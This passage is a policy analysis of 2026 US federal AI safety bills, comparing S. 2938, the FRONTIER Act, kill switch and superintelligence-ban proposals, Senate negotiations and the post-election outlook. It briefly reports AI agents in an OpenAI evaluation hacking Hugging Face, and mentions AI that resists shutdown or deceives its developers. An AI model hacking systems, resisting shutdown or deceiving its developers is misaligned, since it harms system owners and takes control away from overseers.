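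Part of the definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* seems to come from S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal wrote a year earlier. Both bills describe, nearly word for word, AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance. But the definition in S. 2938 also requires autonomy and a potential for self-modification, while under the ban, according to its sponsors' summary, AI need only match people across "a broad range" of tasks.

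That definition is very broad for a permanent prohibition. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale met it. Hawley and Blumenthal could use a loose definition because it led only to a study, but in this bill the definition would determine who goes to prison. The full text may be narrower than the summary, since other accounts of the bill list more specific criteria, such as the ability to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

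The bill had no Republican sponsors when it was introduced. It is the only one of the four main proposals that would deal directly with superintelligence built abroad. MIRI had criticized S. 2938 for not doing so.

| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same threshold, with more duties for richer companies | Companies earning $500 million a year from AI that cost over $100 million in computing | Anyone developing superintelligence, and advanced AI developers during the pause |
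| Who tests | The Energy Department | Developers, with licensed verifiers checking the largest | Nobody has to | A new federal agency would set up reviews |
| Who can stop a model | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | The Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | The Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident | Congress would ban superintelligence outright |
| Effect on state law | No preemption clause | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | No general preemption | Unclear |
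| Sponsors | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat at introduction | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats at introduction | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | 1 independent, 1 Democrat at the announcement |

The FRONTIER Act had the broadest support, with 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It is also the only one of the four that would give the industry the protection it wanted from some state laws. That may explain why it attracted sponsors faster than S. 2938, though the break-in must have helped too. It still got no further than the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, the only referral listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

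### September in the Senate

In the second week of September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. Members of Congress who wanted to regulate AI saw an opportunity, and Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on S. 2938, almost a year after introducing it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their claim that hacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about what such agents could do, and their statement that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

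That sentence is the strongest part of their letter, because the attack came from OpenAI's own evaluation. The rest of the letter supports having some law more than it supports this one, which would not have made OpenAI report the break-in or stop the agents. The letter also doesn't establish whether a government lab would have contained the agents any better.

The more serious effort was in Cruz's committee. In 2025 he had opposed anything resembling prior approval, but by September 2026 he was negotiating a bill about catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week.

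The negotiators were considering a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that the Commerce Secretary could ask a company to prove that it was doing so (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

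A duty of care is vaguer than a testing requirement. That has advantages when nobody knows which tests will matter in two years, because a company couldn't satisfy the duty just by repeating last year's tests. But nobody would know exactly what the law required until the Secretary or a court decided. The AI LEAD Act has the same problem, though under that bill a jury would settle the question after someone was hurt. Under the Senate draft, an official could raise it before anyone was hurt.

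The power to block a model is surprising given Cruz's involvement in the talks. In May 2025, he had invited Sam Altman to agree that government approval would be disastrous. If Cruz was now willing to let the Commerce Department forbid a release, he had gone further than Hawley and Blumenthal, whose bill never allowed that. But the account of the draft comes from anonymous sources, and Cruz could still reject a clause he had discussed in private.

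By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two sides had no agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. Preemption was probably one of the differences he and Klobuchar did not settle before the election, because Democrats generally want federal AI rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Democrats also had a reason to wait if they expected to win in November.

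Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek passage of a narrower bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill immediately unless a senator objects. The bill would require a kill switch controlled by companies, not the government. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably afterward. His own bill does not appear to have become law.

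### Johnson and Trump

Any bill the Senate passed would still have needed the approval of the House and the president. Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Critics of federal testing had raised much the same objection in 2025.

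Trump's objection was more basic. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that the idea of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

Trump's question is reasonable, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Companies do sometimes ask for rules that hurt smaller rivals more than themselves, as David Sacks had accused Anthropic of doing. But if strict rules would bankrupt the companies asking for them, as Trump wrote, their request is better evidence that they are worried than that they are lying.

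His position also made the bills much less likely to become law. A president who calls the danger a hoax has little reason to sign even a weaker bill, and Republicans who supported one would be contradicting him weeks before an election.

### Hawley's liability bill

At a hearing on 30 September, two weeks after the letter, Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He also rejected proposals that would let AI companies coordinate free of antitrust law and help write their own rules. "No, no, no," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

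About a week later, he and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to companies whose agents hack. That law normally requires a person to have broken into a computer on purpose, and there may be no such person when an agent does it unprompted. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be liable, and subject to criminal penalties, for failing to take reasonable precautions when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack.

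This bill fits the Hugging Face case better than S. 2938 does. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, so it could hardly claim it didn't know they might. The parties would instead dispute whether its precautions were reasonable. The bill would also let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general sue to stop an operator or developer, so it wouldn't only punish them after the fact.

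The bill covers only hacking. It would not apply to a model that helped someone make a pathogen, or to one that deceived its developers without breaking into anything. Murphy said the bill would make the heads of AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time", and that threat may change behavior more than the fines in S. 2938. But an executive who expects to win a race to superintelligence may worry less about prosecution than one who sells office software.

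Hawley still supported testing and had asked for a vote on S. 2938 that same month. He could want the government to test AI without believing that it would end the world. His comments suggest that he worried more about careless companies with powerful tools than about machines that nobody could stop.

### The bill with a threshold of $1 billion or 50 people

In mid-October, the press reported that Anthropic had been privately showing lawmakers a draft of another bill, which no member had introduced (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*). The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

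Anthropic's draft resembles the FRONTIER Act and defines catastrophic risk with nearly the same numbers as that bill and California's SB 53. Under both proposals, independent evaluators would examine a company's models and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would then let the Secretary suspend a model and defend the order afterward, while the draft would require the department to persuade a federal judge in Washington first.

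A judge is a useful protection against a Secretary who wants to punish a company for political reasons, but involving one would slow the process. Agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, and a judge would need some time to read the evidence and hear the company's reply.

The draft would also bar any other federal department or official from suspending a model. Anthropic had a particular reason to like that sort of limit, since the Commerce Department had used export controls against its models in June. The company told Politico that the draft followed a framework it had promoted openly since June and that these were sensible policies, which can be true even if the limit also suited Anthropic. The threshold applies to a risk, so a judge could stop a model before it hurt anyone, although some headlines made it sound as if 50 people would have to die first. It would be hard to prove that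 such a risk is imminent, because the harms in question have never happened.

A leading developer was now proposing that a court be able to halt its models, which matters more to the history of S. 2938. In June 2025, Jack Clark had told Ro Khanna that it was too early even to make testing mandatory.

### A new majority

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This doesn't show that they voted about loss of control, because the question combined AI with data centers, and voters in the same election passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. People mostly dislike data centers for their effect on electricity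 bills, water and land.

The largest change for bills like S. 2938 will be in the committees, where Maria Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as head of the Commerce Committee. On 7 October she published a framework on what *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) described as catastrophic risks. It calls for enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and prompt reports of incidents, according to *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* in the National Law Review. This was a considerable shift in emphasis from 2025, when she talked mainly about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as she helped strike the moratorium.

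Sanders is expected to chair the labor committee, where the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had been pending since May 2025. He could give a new version a hearing in his first month, although he had not cosponsored the original by June 2026.

Democrats were less sure how to organize the work. John Hickenlooper, who had asked Altman about voluntary testing in 2025, proposed a select committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint House-Senate committee, but on 1 December he lost the race for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a public position on the question. In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel because it would take subjects away from their committees. Cruz also thought taking AI away from existing committees made "no sense", but he told the Associated Press that he hoped the parties would find common ground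 on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

A special committee could build up knowledge that Congress lacks. It could also become another discussion forum while the committees that can mark up bills wait for its conclusions, which is roughly what happened with Schumer's forums in 2023.

House members also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It had more than two dozen members by the end of November. Joining a caucus commits members to very little, but a year earlier it would have been hard to name two dozen House members who had said anything serious about the subject.

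The new majority made the FRONTIER Act less bipartisan. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would make federal rules a minimum and leave stronger state laws in force. It would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Beall had described that practice to Moran as a red line in 2025. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Trahan no longer needed him to get a bill through the House, but she would still need Republicans in the Senate.

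Lawmakers have other plans for the 120th Congress. Lieu intends to push the kill switch bill again. Mark Warner has proposed that NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. Khanna, who cosponsored the ban on superintelligence, plans a bill that would, until federal safeguards exist, prohibit models that can improve themselves. Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal safety standards with fines and independent checks.

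Few of these can pass on Democratic votes alone. With 56 senators, the party needs four Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill. Hawley, Cruz and Kennedy had each sponsored or negotiated a measure on dangerous AI in September, but each wanted something different. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. National Law Review therefore expected hearings and demands for documents first, and considered gridlock a real possibility. House Democratic committee leaders had already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies could refuse, but the same members will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

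A measure could still pass as part of a must-pass bill, as happened with the NDAA in 2025. In early December 2026, members of both parties were trying to add chip export limits to the next NDAA, including parts of the Chip Security Act that John Moolenaar had promoted at the China hearing. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions. There was no similar agreement on testing or shutting down models.

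The whistleblower bill, the AI LEAD Act, S. 2938 and the bills of 2026 will almost certainly expire with the 119th Congress on 3 January 2027. Hawley and Blumenthal will still be senators and can reintroduce S. 2938, but it would have a new number and colleagues would have to sign on again as cosponsors. The Pentagon's AGI committee will continue because the provision creating it is already law. Its report to Congress is due four weeks after the 119th Congress ends.
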